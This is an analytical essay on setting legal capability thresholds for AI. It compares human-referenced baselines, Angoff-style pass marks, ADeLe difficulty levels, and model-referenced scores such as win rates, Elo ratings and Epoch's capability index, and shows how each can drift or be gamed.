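In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model must choose what to write down, and it carries these notes forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

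These features matter more than how long the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score was from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

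Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to do a test under the same conditions, but that principle doesn't settle which harness gives a fairer comparison with people. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had worked out a few moves earlier, which makes the Provider Adapter seem closer to their situation. They had no scratch pad, whereas the Standard harness is built around written notes. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter.

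Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, even though the model itself stays the same. Testing the whole system still seems right for a rule that restricts capable systems, because that is what users will get. If developers could choose the harness, one that wanted to avoid restrictions could choose whichever harness its model scored lowest in. A cutoff at 90% of human efficiency would have covered Astra in one harness but not in the other.

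### Human scores drift

An IQ score depends on when the people it is compared with took the test. A test publisher gives the test to a group of people, called the norm sample, and scales their results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. For much of the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the last, and average scores in the United States rose by about 3 points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Publishers deal with it by periodically testing a new sample and resetting the average to 100, after which the same answers give a lower IQ.

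In American death penalty cases, the age of an IQ test's norms can determine whether a defendant may be executed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. States commonly look for an IQ of about 70 or below and consider how well the person copes with everyday life. If a defendant scores 74 on a test whose norms are twenty years old, and norms become too generous by 3 points a decade, the corrected score is 68. Courts have disagreed about whether to make this correction. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a strict cutoff at 70 because it ignored the error in any single test score.

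The same drift would affect an AI system. Suppose a model scores exactly at the human median, and the regulator tests a new sample twenty years later. If people have gained the equivalent of 6 IQ points, the same answers now put the model at the 34th percentile, and the restrictions no longer apply to it even though it hasn't changed. The IQ gains were also larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so the bars for different tasks would probably move by different amounts.

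That would take decades, but AI tools could change human scores much faster. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may be due to mathematicians becoming more open about using AI. Even so, a regulator who measured mathematicians at work, with their usual tools, could have got quite different results in spring and autumn.

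### What if the people use AI?

If a regulator lets people use AI tools, the human score partly measures the tools. If people may even use the model under test, they can copy its answers, so the median person should do about as well as the model, and better if people can spot some of its mistakes. The model could score well above them only if they often overruled it when it was right. The score would still be a percentile of people, but the cutoff would depend on which AI models exist, as it does in a model-referenced rule.

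Comparing a model with people who use AI shows whether people still add anything to what the model can do alone, which an employer might care about a great deal. But an AI-assisted baseline is a bad basis for a cap on capability, because it rises with the capability that the cap is supposed to limit.

If a regulator bans AI tools, it has to enforce the ban. Epoch and ARC Prize both tested people in person. Online testing is cheaper, but paid participants can secretly paste the questions into a chatbot. Suppose 30 out of 100 participants do this, and the chatbot does better than any of the other 70. The top half of the sample then consists of the 30 who cheated and only 20 honest participants, so the apparent human median is the 71st percentile of unaided people.

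In the earlier example, skilled adults had a median score of 70% and a 90th percentile of 85%. If their scores roughly follow a bell curve, cheating on this scale would raise the bar to about 77%, and Model B, which scored 72%, would no longer count as competent. A developer whose model was close to the bar would therefore have little reason to object to poor supervision.

Good reporting makes problems like these easier to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires them to state how many people took the human test, what their qualifications were and how the company recruited them. Companies should also describe the conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. If there was no human test, they should explain why and give another point of comparison. OpenAI's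 bar exam claim wouldn't have met this standard, since outsiders had to work out which candidates GPT-4 had probably been compared with. Epoch and ARC Prize come much closer, and ARC Prize has published every human move on its public games.

### Dating and freezing the sample

A rule could stop the human reference from drifting by tying it to one fixed sample of people. For example, it might define competence at legal analysis as the median score of 1,000 licensed lawyers who took a particular test in 2026 under supervision and without AI. That score would remain the reference even if later lawyers did better or worse, with or without AI. The rule would also have to specify the time limit, how to choose the harness and how to calculate the baseline, since ARC-AGI-3's baseline moved when only the calculation changed.

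Whether to freeze the human sample depends on what the rule is for. A death penalty case compares a defendant with other people of his own time, so old norms give the wrong answer. A cap on AI capability needs a fixed bar, so freezing the sample is better. A rule meant to protect jobs might need new samples, because employers will compare AI systems with the workers they can hire now.

Freezing the reference, though, makes any error in the original sample permanent. With 100 people, the median in the example was uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points, and a regulator who never tests anyone else will never find out whether it was too high or too low. It would be worth paying for a much larger sample at the start.

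A frozen sample also can't answer new questions. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks, and questions that leak into training data need replacing. The lawyers of 2026 won't be available in 2036 as they were in 2026, and by then it may be hard to find lawyers who regularly work without AI. The regulator could prepare by giving the original sample far more questions than the first test needs and keeping the extra ones secret. That would be expensive, and it wouldn't help with kinds of task that nobody thought of in 2026.

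Once the sample is frozen, the rule no longer needs to mention people. As with the California school-leaving exam, the human median has become a pass mark, and the 1,000 lawyers' scores are a reason for choosing that mark over another.

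## What does a fixed pass mark measure?

A regulator who writes an 80% pass mark into a rule is claiming that a score of 80% on a particular set of questions counts as competent. Someone has to make that judgment, and in medical education it is often a panel of judges using a procedure that the American test specialist William Angoff described in 1971.

### How judges set a mark

In the Angoff method, each judge estimates the chance that a barely competent person would answer each test question correctly. The average of these estimates is the judge's mark, and the average of the judges' marks is the pass mark. If a judge estimates 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for three questions, they expect a barely competent person to get 2.1 of them right on average, so their mark is 70%.

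The ability needed to reach a fixed pass mark depends on how hard the questions are. *Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* warns that a school that uses 60% for every exam gives an unfair advantage to students who happen to sit an easier one. Angoff judges would set a higher pass mark for the easier exam, so that passing requires the same ability on both.

The weak point is the idea of a barely competent person. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, found that examiners ask judges to imagine a minimally "acceptable", "competent", "proficient" or "qualified" candidate. Their own institution used to define a minimally competent graduate as one who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin. This is circular, because the judges' job was to set that standard. Judges may instead rely on memories of past students who barely passed,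 which makes the mark partly norm-referenced to a group that nobody recorded.

Burr and colleagues would rather ask judges what every candidate should know. Judges could rate, for example, how often a doctor needs a piece of knowledge and how much harm a mistake would do.

Neither version carries over easily to AI. Medical teachers have met many barely competent students, but nobody has similar experience of barely competent AI systems. Judges could imagine a person instead, but then the mark would be a human standard based on impressions. Asking what a system should know doesn't work well either. Doctors need certain knowledge to practise safely, but a cap on AI has to identify the level of ability at which a system becomes worth restricting. That depends on risk, which grading students does little to prepare judges to assess.

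### How far panels disagree

George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, compared two pass marks for a 50-question psychiatry exam that 78 medical students sat in Birmingham. Seven judges using a version of the Angoff method set the mark at 58%, and all 78 students passed. A norm-referenced mark, one standard deviation below the average score, would have failed 12 of them. In another study they cite, the Angoff mark was stricter, failing 56.5% of students while the norm-referenced mark failed 10.1%.

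The seven judges' combined estimates had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. That figure is for the average of all seven judges. The Spearman-Brown formula, the standard conversion, gives a reliability of only about 0.4 for one judge. Three of the judges rated the same paper again six months later, and their new estimates correlated with their old ones at 0.59 to 0.74.

Different institutions can disagree much more. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* compared the standards that schools set for the same 49 questions. The correlation between schools ranged from −0.12 to 0.63, so at the low end, one school's view of which questions were easy did not predict another's. Judges also tended to underestimate the difficulty of hard questions and overestimate the difficulty of easy ones. On a hard test, this bias makes the pass mark too high. Tests for advanced AI are usually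 hard, so a panel would probably set the pass mark too high and leave some competent systems unrestricted.

More judges would help up to a point. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels and found little benefit beyond 15 to 20 judges unless the test was very short. But they also cite a study in which it took at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95% sure the mark was within one question of the right one. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, 15 judges would be within about 2.4 questions with the same certainty, and five within about 4.2.

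The simulation also assumes that a true mark exists. Adding people to a real panel only brings its mark closer to the average opinion of the people it could have recruited, and they may all share the same mistake.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use pass marks without convening a panel. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To test for this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

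The test covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

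Each domain consists of smaller tasks, usually worth between one and four percentage points. The way a system passes varies a great deal from task to task:

| Kind of bar | Example |
|---|---|
| A chosen accuracy | Over 85% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense |
| A human score, written in as a number | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a logic test |
| A human percentile | On Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th |
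| An exam grade | A 5, the top grade, in Advanced Placement (AP) Chemistry, an American high-school exam |
| The typical well-educated adult | Listing uses for a pencil in 60 seconds |
| The tester's judgement | Spotting what is odd about a piece of music |

GPT-5's 57% is therefore a weighted count of passes against several kinds of threshold, not 57% of human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for choosing 85% on PIQA instead of 80% or 90%. The 86% on LogiQA came from people, but it won't change if people get better at logic puzzles. The threshold for pencil uses could change, because it depends on which adults a tester compares the system with.

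The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but fixed pass marks determine the result, and many well-educated adults would fall short of 100%. The pass mark on Raven's matrices is the 90th percentile, so 90% of the comparison population would lose points. Full marks also require multivariate calculus and enough knowledge to earn top grades in about six AP subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test, rather than someone with a college degree. They report no total scores for actual people, so there is no evidence of what a well-educated adult would score.

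The all-or-nothing marking also hides how close a system came to passing. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five tests, including one on reading clocks. A system with 95% on four of them and 79% on clocks gets no points, the same as a system that can't process images. GPT-5 got zero here, and its total doesn't show whether it narrowly missed the points or failed completely.

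The total can also hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. Lawmakers who used only the total would have to decide whether such a system counted as general.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended their score for public debate, and it would need tightening before a regulator could use it. They let testers use the best tests available at the time, which helps the framework stay current. But they also expect different people to arrive at different scores, so two honest testers could put the same model on opposite sides of a legal cutoff. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals in August 2026.

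### Grading the questions by difficulty

A pass mark such as 85% is meaningful only for a particular set of questions. Burden uses mazes to explain an alternative. A tester can report the largest maze a system solves reliably, instead of the share of mazes it solved. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test would raise the share solved but not the size of the largest maze solved reliably.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, apply this idea to the European Union's legal category of general-purpose AI models. They wrote the report as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. From a list of 14 abilities, they keep the four they think most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and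 quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that others could reasonably choose a different four.

They measure these abilities with Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Every question gets a level for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, from 0 for no demand to above 5 for extreme demand. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A language model assigns the levels using written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its work.

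Suppose a tester wants to measure a model's logical reasoning. The tester takes all the questions with a logical demand of 3 and discards any that demand more than 3 of another ability, since the model might fail those for a different reason. The tester then calculates the share of the remaining questions the model gets right, and repeats this for the other levels. The model's score for logical reasoning is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

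Angoff judges also rate each question's difficulty, but they use those ratings to set the pass mark, so it has to change when the questions do. ADeLe builds difficulty into the scale itself, so a regulator could replace every question and still require level 4.

However, the scale depends on the language model that grades the questions. Zhou and colleagues expect the method to predict performance better as language models get better at this grading. If a regulator switched to a better grader, some level-4 questions might become level 3, and some AI systems could change status as a result. To keep a cutoff fixed, the regulator would need to keep the same grader, or at least check that the new one agrees with the old.

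### What does level 4 mean?

Burden and colleagues propose to calibrate the levels on people, so that one person in 10 can answer a level-1 question, one in 100 a level-2 question, and so on. At the lower levels, they think a few dozen answers per question from participants recruited online would be enough. Those participants would need supervision to stop them from using chatbots.

The higher levels are much harder to calibrate. At level 5, a tester would need about 100,000 people to expect one correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from a curve fitted to the results at lower levels, and recruiting experts to confirm that somebody can answer the hardest questions. This is a sensible way to save money, but the link between the top levels and human performance would then rest mostly on extrapolation.

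The choice of cutoff depends on these levels. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe one, but they say that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations of "competent" performance. On their proposed human scale, a model at level 4 would have an even chance of answering questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, which most people would consider well above competent. But the model scores in their report use the original ADeLe levels, which have not been calibrated to that scale, so a 4.0 there may represent much lower ability. Until someone does the calibration, legislators can't know how 4.0 compares with human performance.

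The regulator must then combine the scores for the four domains. Suppose a model scores 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5, for an ordinary average of 4.0. Its geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) is 3.9 and its harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals) is 3.75, because a low score reduces these means more than it reduces the ordinary average. With a cutoff of 4.0, the model is general by the ordinary average and narrow by the other two. A regulator could instead count the domains in which the model scores at least 4.0. The model would then be general if the rule required three domains and narrow if it required all four.

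This choice mattered little for the averages of the fifteen real models in the report, since each was about equally good at everything. OpenAI's o1, for example, averaged 5.33, 5.26 or 5.19, depending on the formula. The level of the cutoff mattered much more, as six of the models show:

| Model | Ordinary average | Cutoff 3.5 | Cutoff 4.0 | Cutoff 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
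| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | General | Narrow | Narrow |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | General | Narrow | Narrow |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | General | General | Narrow |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | General | General | Narrow |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | General | General | General |

Burden and colleagues defend 4.0 partly by saying that it captures models experts intuitively consider general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as their example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their own results, so it would fall just short of 4.0.

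The argument is more troubling than the slip because it justifies a level of ability by pointing to the models that reach it. Burden and colleagues also recommend periodically recalibrating the cutoff in light of new models' performance. If a regulator kept raising the cutoff so that only the best current models qualified, it would be model-referenced in practice, even though it was still stated as a level of ability.

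### When a percentile becomes a pass mark

A human-referenced rule can turn into a criterion-referenced one just as easily. In the earlier example of a frozen norm sample, a model counts as competent if it matches the median of 1,000 lawyers tested in 2026. If that median was 70%, the rule passes the same models as a 70% pass mark for as long as the questions stay the same.

Two differences remain, in how the regulator justifies the mark and in how the regulator maintains it.

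The lawyers' median is a measurement, so critics can check it. They might show that the sample contained too many recent graduates, or that some lawyers had secretly used AI. The regulator would then have good reason to think the mark was wrong, and could test more lawyers to find out by how much. Critics of an Angoff mark can show that the judges disagreed or had an odd idea of bare competence, but they can't find out what the mark should have been by measuring anything.

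The median score among lawyers doesn't show that the typical lawyer does the task well enough. If most lawyers miss an important clause in a contract, a model can match the median and miss it too. A panel could decide that missing the clause is unacceptable even if most lawyers miss it. For a cap on capability, the panel could also decide that a system becomes worrying well below the human median, or only far above it.

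The two marks also have to be maintained differently when questions leak and the regulator replaces them. To keep the lawyers' median, the regulator must work out what the lawyers of 2026 would have scored on the new questions. That requires spare questions that they answered at the time, or a statistical link between the two versions of the test. To keep the panel's mark, the regulator only needs judges to rate the new questions. This takes much less work, but the Australian results suggest that a new panel could apply quite different standards.

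The human figures in the AGI score are poorly supported both as human comparisons and as pass marks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say which people the 86% on LogiQA came from, and no panel has explained why 86% is enough. If the questions changed, nobody could work out from their paper how to adjust the mark.

### Are pass marks arbitrary?

George and colleagues report that Glass, who described the California school-leaving exam, thought every method in which judges pick the mark was arbitrary and therefore fundamentally flawed. Other specialists have replied that all standards are ultimately policy decisions, and that careful judges can still make reasonable ones. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* argues that arbitrariness isn't a problem unless the mark is erratic or capricious. It measured the inconsistency of individual judges and found errors of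 about 0.10 to 0.14 on the probability scale, which it doesn't consider serious.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Many legal thresholds could reasonably have been set elsewhere. A voting age has to be some number, and 18 is a reasonable one, even though people don't suddenly become wise enough to vote on their eighteenth birthday.

But a voting age of 17 or 19 would change the status of only a small share of the population, whereas two defensible ways of setting a pass mark can give different results for nearly half a class. It would be more useful to ask how many verdicts would change if another equally qualified panel had set the mark. In the earlier example, the models scored 60%, 72% and 82%, and the pass mark was 80%. A panel that chose 75% would have reached the same three verdicts, but one that chose 84% would have found no model competent. A regulator could convene two or three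 panels and publish the range of their marks to show which models' status depended on the choice of panel.

Switching to human percentiles still requires an arbitrary choice. George and colleagues call their own norm-referenced mark, one standard deviation below the average, "entirely arbitrary". A legislator who picks the median of skilled adults could equally have picked the 60th percentile, and must also decide who counts as skilled. Glass's objection is strongest against numbers given without reasons, such as the 85% on PIQA, and much weaker when a panel has explained what someone below the mark can't do and why that matters.

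### What faulty questions do to a mark

All these marks depend on correct answers getting credit. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 40 of the 400 questions in the earlier example, so correct answers to those questions get no credit. A perfect system would then score only 90%. To reach the 80% pass mark, a system needs 320 correct answers from the 360 sound questions, or 89% of them. More generally, if a share *f* of the questions is faulty in this way, a pass mark of *m* requires *m*/(1 − *f*) on the sound ones.

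High pass marks are the most vulnerable to errors in a test's answer key. One way to earn full marks for geometry in the AGI score is to get more than 95% on a standard set of problems. If the key were wrong for 5% or more of those problems, no system could reach that mark, however good it was at geometry. ADeLe's 50% success rule is far more robust. If 10% of questions were faulty, a model would need to get 56% of the rest right. Burden and colleagues mention wrongly labelled questions as one reason why benchmark scores level off before 100%. A regulator who didn't know about these errors could mistake them for a limit on what models can do.

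Other faults make a test easier. A grader may accept bad answers, or a model may have memorised a published answer key, including its mistakes. A model can then pass with less competence than the pass mark suggests.

Correcting the questions can change a model's status too. A model that got 300 of the 360 sound questions right originally scored 75% and failed. Once the regulator removes the 40 faulty questions, the same answers score 83% and pass. If judges set the mark assuming the answer keys were right, the rule now means what they intended, although they should also drop their ratings of the 40 questions from the average.

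A pass mark based on people's scores also needs correcting, because people lost points on the faulty questions too. The median skilled adult in the example scored 70%, or 280 correct answers out of 400. After the correction for faulty questions, those 280 answers are worth 78%. If the regulator left the mark at 70%, a model could pass with only 252 correct answers, 28 fewer than the median adult. To avoid this, the regulator has to rescore the people as well as the models, which requires a record of how each person answered each question.

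In Epoch AI's 2025 FrontierMath contest, the average team of mathematicians solved 19% of the questions. Epoch has since corrected many of the questions in the benchmark. If a law had adopted 19% as the human standard, Epoch would now have to rescore the teams' answers wherever the corrections affected the contest. For any question whose wording had changed, the old answers might be unusable, and Epoch would have to test new teams.

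## How does scoring against other models work?

A regulator who compares AI models only with each other doesn't need a panel of judges or a sample of people. The four common methods are to count how often a model outranks the others, to rate models from head-to-head contests, to fit a single scale to the results of many tests, and to name one model and check whether others match it. The methods differ most in how much a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

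### Ranks and win rates

A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it outscores. Its mean win rate is the average over all the tests.

Suppose models A and B take two tests, and each wins one. Both have a mean win rate of 0.5. Then another company releases model C, which comes between A and B on test 1 and last on test 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (order: A, C, B) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
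| Test 2 (order: B, A, C) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean win rate | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A's and B's answers and scores have not changed, but A is now well ahead. If a rule required a mean win rate of 0.6, the release of C would have caused A to be counted as competent.

B's developer could respond by releasing a model D that comes last on test 1 and between B and A on test 2. A and B would then tie again, this time at 0.67, and both would count as competent. Neither C nor D is better overall than A or B, so a developer could build models like these cheaply just to move a rival across the cutoff.

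HELM, a family of public leaderboards from Stanford University, originally ranked language models by mean win rate, in which a lead of half a point counts the same as a lead of fifty. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) switched to the mean score for a new leaderboard because the mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison and because tiny differences in score can reverse a rank. On the new leaderboard, the top two models had mean scores of 0.679 and 0.674, and the top ten were within 0.07 of each other.

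### Why can't a better formula fix this?

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that the problem goes deeper than the win-rate formula. They treat a collection of tests as an election in which the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every voting system based only on rankings has to give something up. With at least three tests and three models, and any pattern of rankings possible, no method of combining ranks can always meet these conditions:

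- No single test decides the overall order by itself.
- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on where other models come.

Win rates meet the first two conditions, so they have to break the third, as they did when C arrived.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how large this effect could be on eleven real leaderboards that used win rates, including three from HELM. They took the top 20% of models on each (13 models, for HELM's accuracy ranking) and searched for the set of weaker models that would change their order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, adding weaker models could move at least one leading model by half the length of the ranking or more. This is a worst case, but it's the right one to consider for a law, because companies would also have a reason to search for models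 that change the ranking.

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids Arrow's theorem, but the ranking can still be unstable because tests with widely spread scores have more influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of the correct answers on a test with random ones, which squeezes the models' scores together without changing their order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, even when each test kept at least half of its original answers, one of the 100 models could move about 45 places.

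The leaderboards whose tests ranked the models most differently also tended to be the least stable. This is a problem for a generality cutoff, because its tests have to cover very different abilities. A collection of near-identical tests would be stable but would be a poor measure of generality.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

The Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. Each player has a rating, *R*, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

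probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger side a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

In a contest between language models, a judge usually picks the better of two answers to the same request. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site for these contests, the judges are members of the public. A program then finds the ratings that best fit all the results together.

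The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 to every model's rating would leave *R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub> and every prediction unchanged. A rating of 1,500 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a point on the scale. Suppose three models have ratings of 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600, and the publisher keeps the average at 1,500. A new model then enters at 1,800, which raises the average to 1,575, so the publisher has to lower every rating by 75 points. A legal cutoff at 1,500 would no longer cover the middle model, now rated 1,425. Fixing one old model's rating instead would have prevented this drop.

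Adding a third model can change the rating gap between two others when the results don't fit the formula's assumption that a model's strength is a single number. Suppose A and B have met 100 times and won 50 each, so they have equal ratings. Then C joins and plays each of them 100 times, losing 75 contests to A and 60 to B. The best-fitting ratings now put A about 36 points above B, which implies that A should win 55% of their contests, although they have split them evenly. This effect is much smaller than the one on win rates, and it reflects real evidence that A does better than B against C. But it could still change the verdict on a model close to the cutoff.

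### Professionals or other models as opponents

OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test, shows how much a model's score depends on whose work it is compared with. AI models produce the kind of work that people in 44 occupations do, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts from the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's work as good or better.

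Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a language model compare two AI models' work on GDPval tasks and turns the results into Elo-type ratings. It therefore scores models against each other, whereas GDPval originally compared them with professionals' work.

Suppose model X beats the professionals 30% of the time and model Y beats them 20% of the time, which puts X about 94 points ahead of Y on an Elo scale. The next year, both companies release new versions that are 200 points stronger and beat the professionals 58% and 44% of the time. If the new models were scored only against each other, X would still be about 94 points ahead. That gap doesn't reflect how much both models improved against the professionals, which is the change that would matter most to a regulator or to the professionals.

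A publisher could recover this information by including the professionals' work in the comparisons as if it came from another model. The work's rating would give the scale a human reference point, and the same work could be compared with many later models. The usual questions about a norm sample would then apply, such as whether the people who produced the work were typical of their occupation.

A language model can grade thousands of pairs cheaply, but Xu and colleagues warn that such judges may favour models similar to themselves. HELM Capabilities uses three judges from different companies on its open-ended tests and averages their scores. If a regulator relied on a single AI judge and later replaced it with a newer one, ratings might change even if the rated models stayed the same.

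### One scale fitted to many tests

Models can be rated on a common scale without being compared head to head. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scale from ordinary test results that Epoch AI had collected for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data include 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. This is enough because the results overlap. If one model has taken only easy tests and another only hard ones, the two can still be compared through models that have taken both kinds.

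Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit more capable scores 88% and a model half a unit less capable scores 12%. A program takes a few seconds to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the real scores.

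As with Elo ratings, the data can't determine where zero falls on the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. The data also can't determine the size of a unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves them the same too. Ho and colleagues settled both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

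Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it converts the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. A score of 140 is therefore halfway between the two models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only when compared between models.

Relating the scores to human work makes them easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but they call this way of reading the scores fairly speculative.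 A regulator who relied on it would also be comparing models with people again, since somebody has to time people on the tasks.

### Why can an unchanged model's score move?

A model's score on Epoch's index can change from one edition to the next even though the model stays the same, because Epoch refits the whole scale when the data change. Only the two anchor models are certain to keep their scores.

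The other scores can change for several reasons. New models' results alter the estimated difficulty of benchmarks that older models have already taken. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch also rescales scores on tests with known errors so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, for example, had errors in 43% of the questions in Tiers 1 to 3, so a raw score of 40% would count as about 70%. If a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a test, Epoch includes only the corrected result in the index.

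The anchors can also change a model's score. Suppose new data make GPT-5 look stronger compared with every other model. Its score is fixed at 150, so the scale stretches and a model between the two anchors gets a lower score.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain roughly 13 index points a year, so a refit that moved a model from 142.3 to 142.7 would shift it by less than two weeks of progress. That shift would matter for a model very close to a cutoff, or under a rule that singled out the leader. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

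A larger change is possible if Epoch AI ever moves the anchors. The rough plan, according to a reply to a question about *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, was to keep them as new benchmarks arrive, but Epoch says elsewhere that it may revisit them. A law that used an index score would need to name the edition or specify what happens when the publisher recalibrates.

It would also be hard to switch to another index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used a threshold on Epoch's scale and then repeated the analysis on two others. There was no conversion between the scales, so it chose thresholds at the same percentile of the papers in its collection. These were 94.7 points on the Arena's Elo scale and 5.0 points on Artificial Analysis's index. A different collection of papers could have given different thresholds.

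### What if the index changes its tests?

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index averages a model's results on a set of tests. Suppose a law set the cutoff for generality at a score of 55, and the company then replaced some of the tests with harder ones. A model whose score fell from 61 to 53 as a result would go from general to narrow under the law, even though it was no less capable than before.

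A fitted index estimates how hard each test is, so it can correct for harder tests if enough models have taken both the old and the new ones. This makes it safer to update than an average, although its scores can also shift a little when the publisher refits it.

A model's average score on a given set of tests doesn't depend on how other models do, so it isn't strictly model-referenced. But publishers choose the tests with current models in mind. Xu and colleagues, for example, considered whether the best models had already saturated a test before including it in HELM Capabilities. If a publisher keeps replacing tests once the best models do well on them, the ability needed to score 55 will rise as those models improve.

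### Can one number measure generality?

Epoch's index reduces a model's capabilities to one number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted capabilities explain about 81% of the variation, but the errors have a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in nearly the same data. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

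Two models could therefore have the same index score even though one is good at more tasks than the other. A generality cutoff needs a count of tasks, and the index doesn't provide one. A regulator could set a minimum score on each benchmark and count how many a model meets, but would then need a reference for each minimum.

The index gives highly specialised models low scores, as a measure used for a generality cutoff should. But it leaves out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. A chess engine would have no score, so the law would have to treat missing scores as evidence of narrowness or require developers to run more tests.

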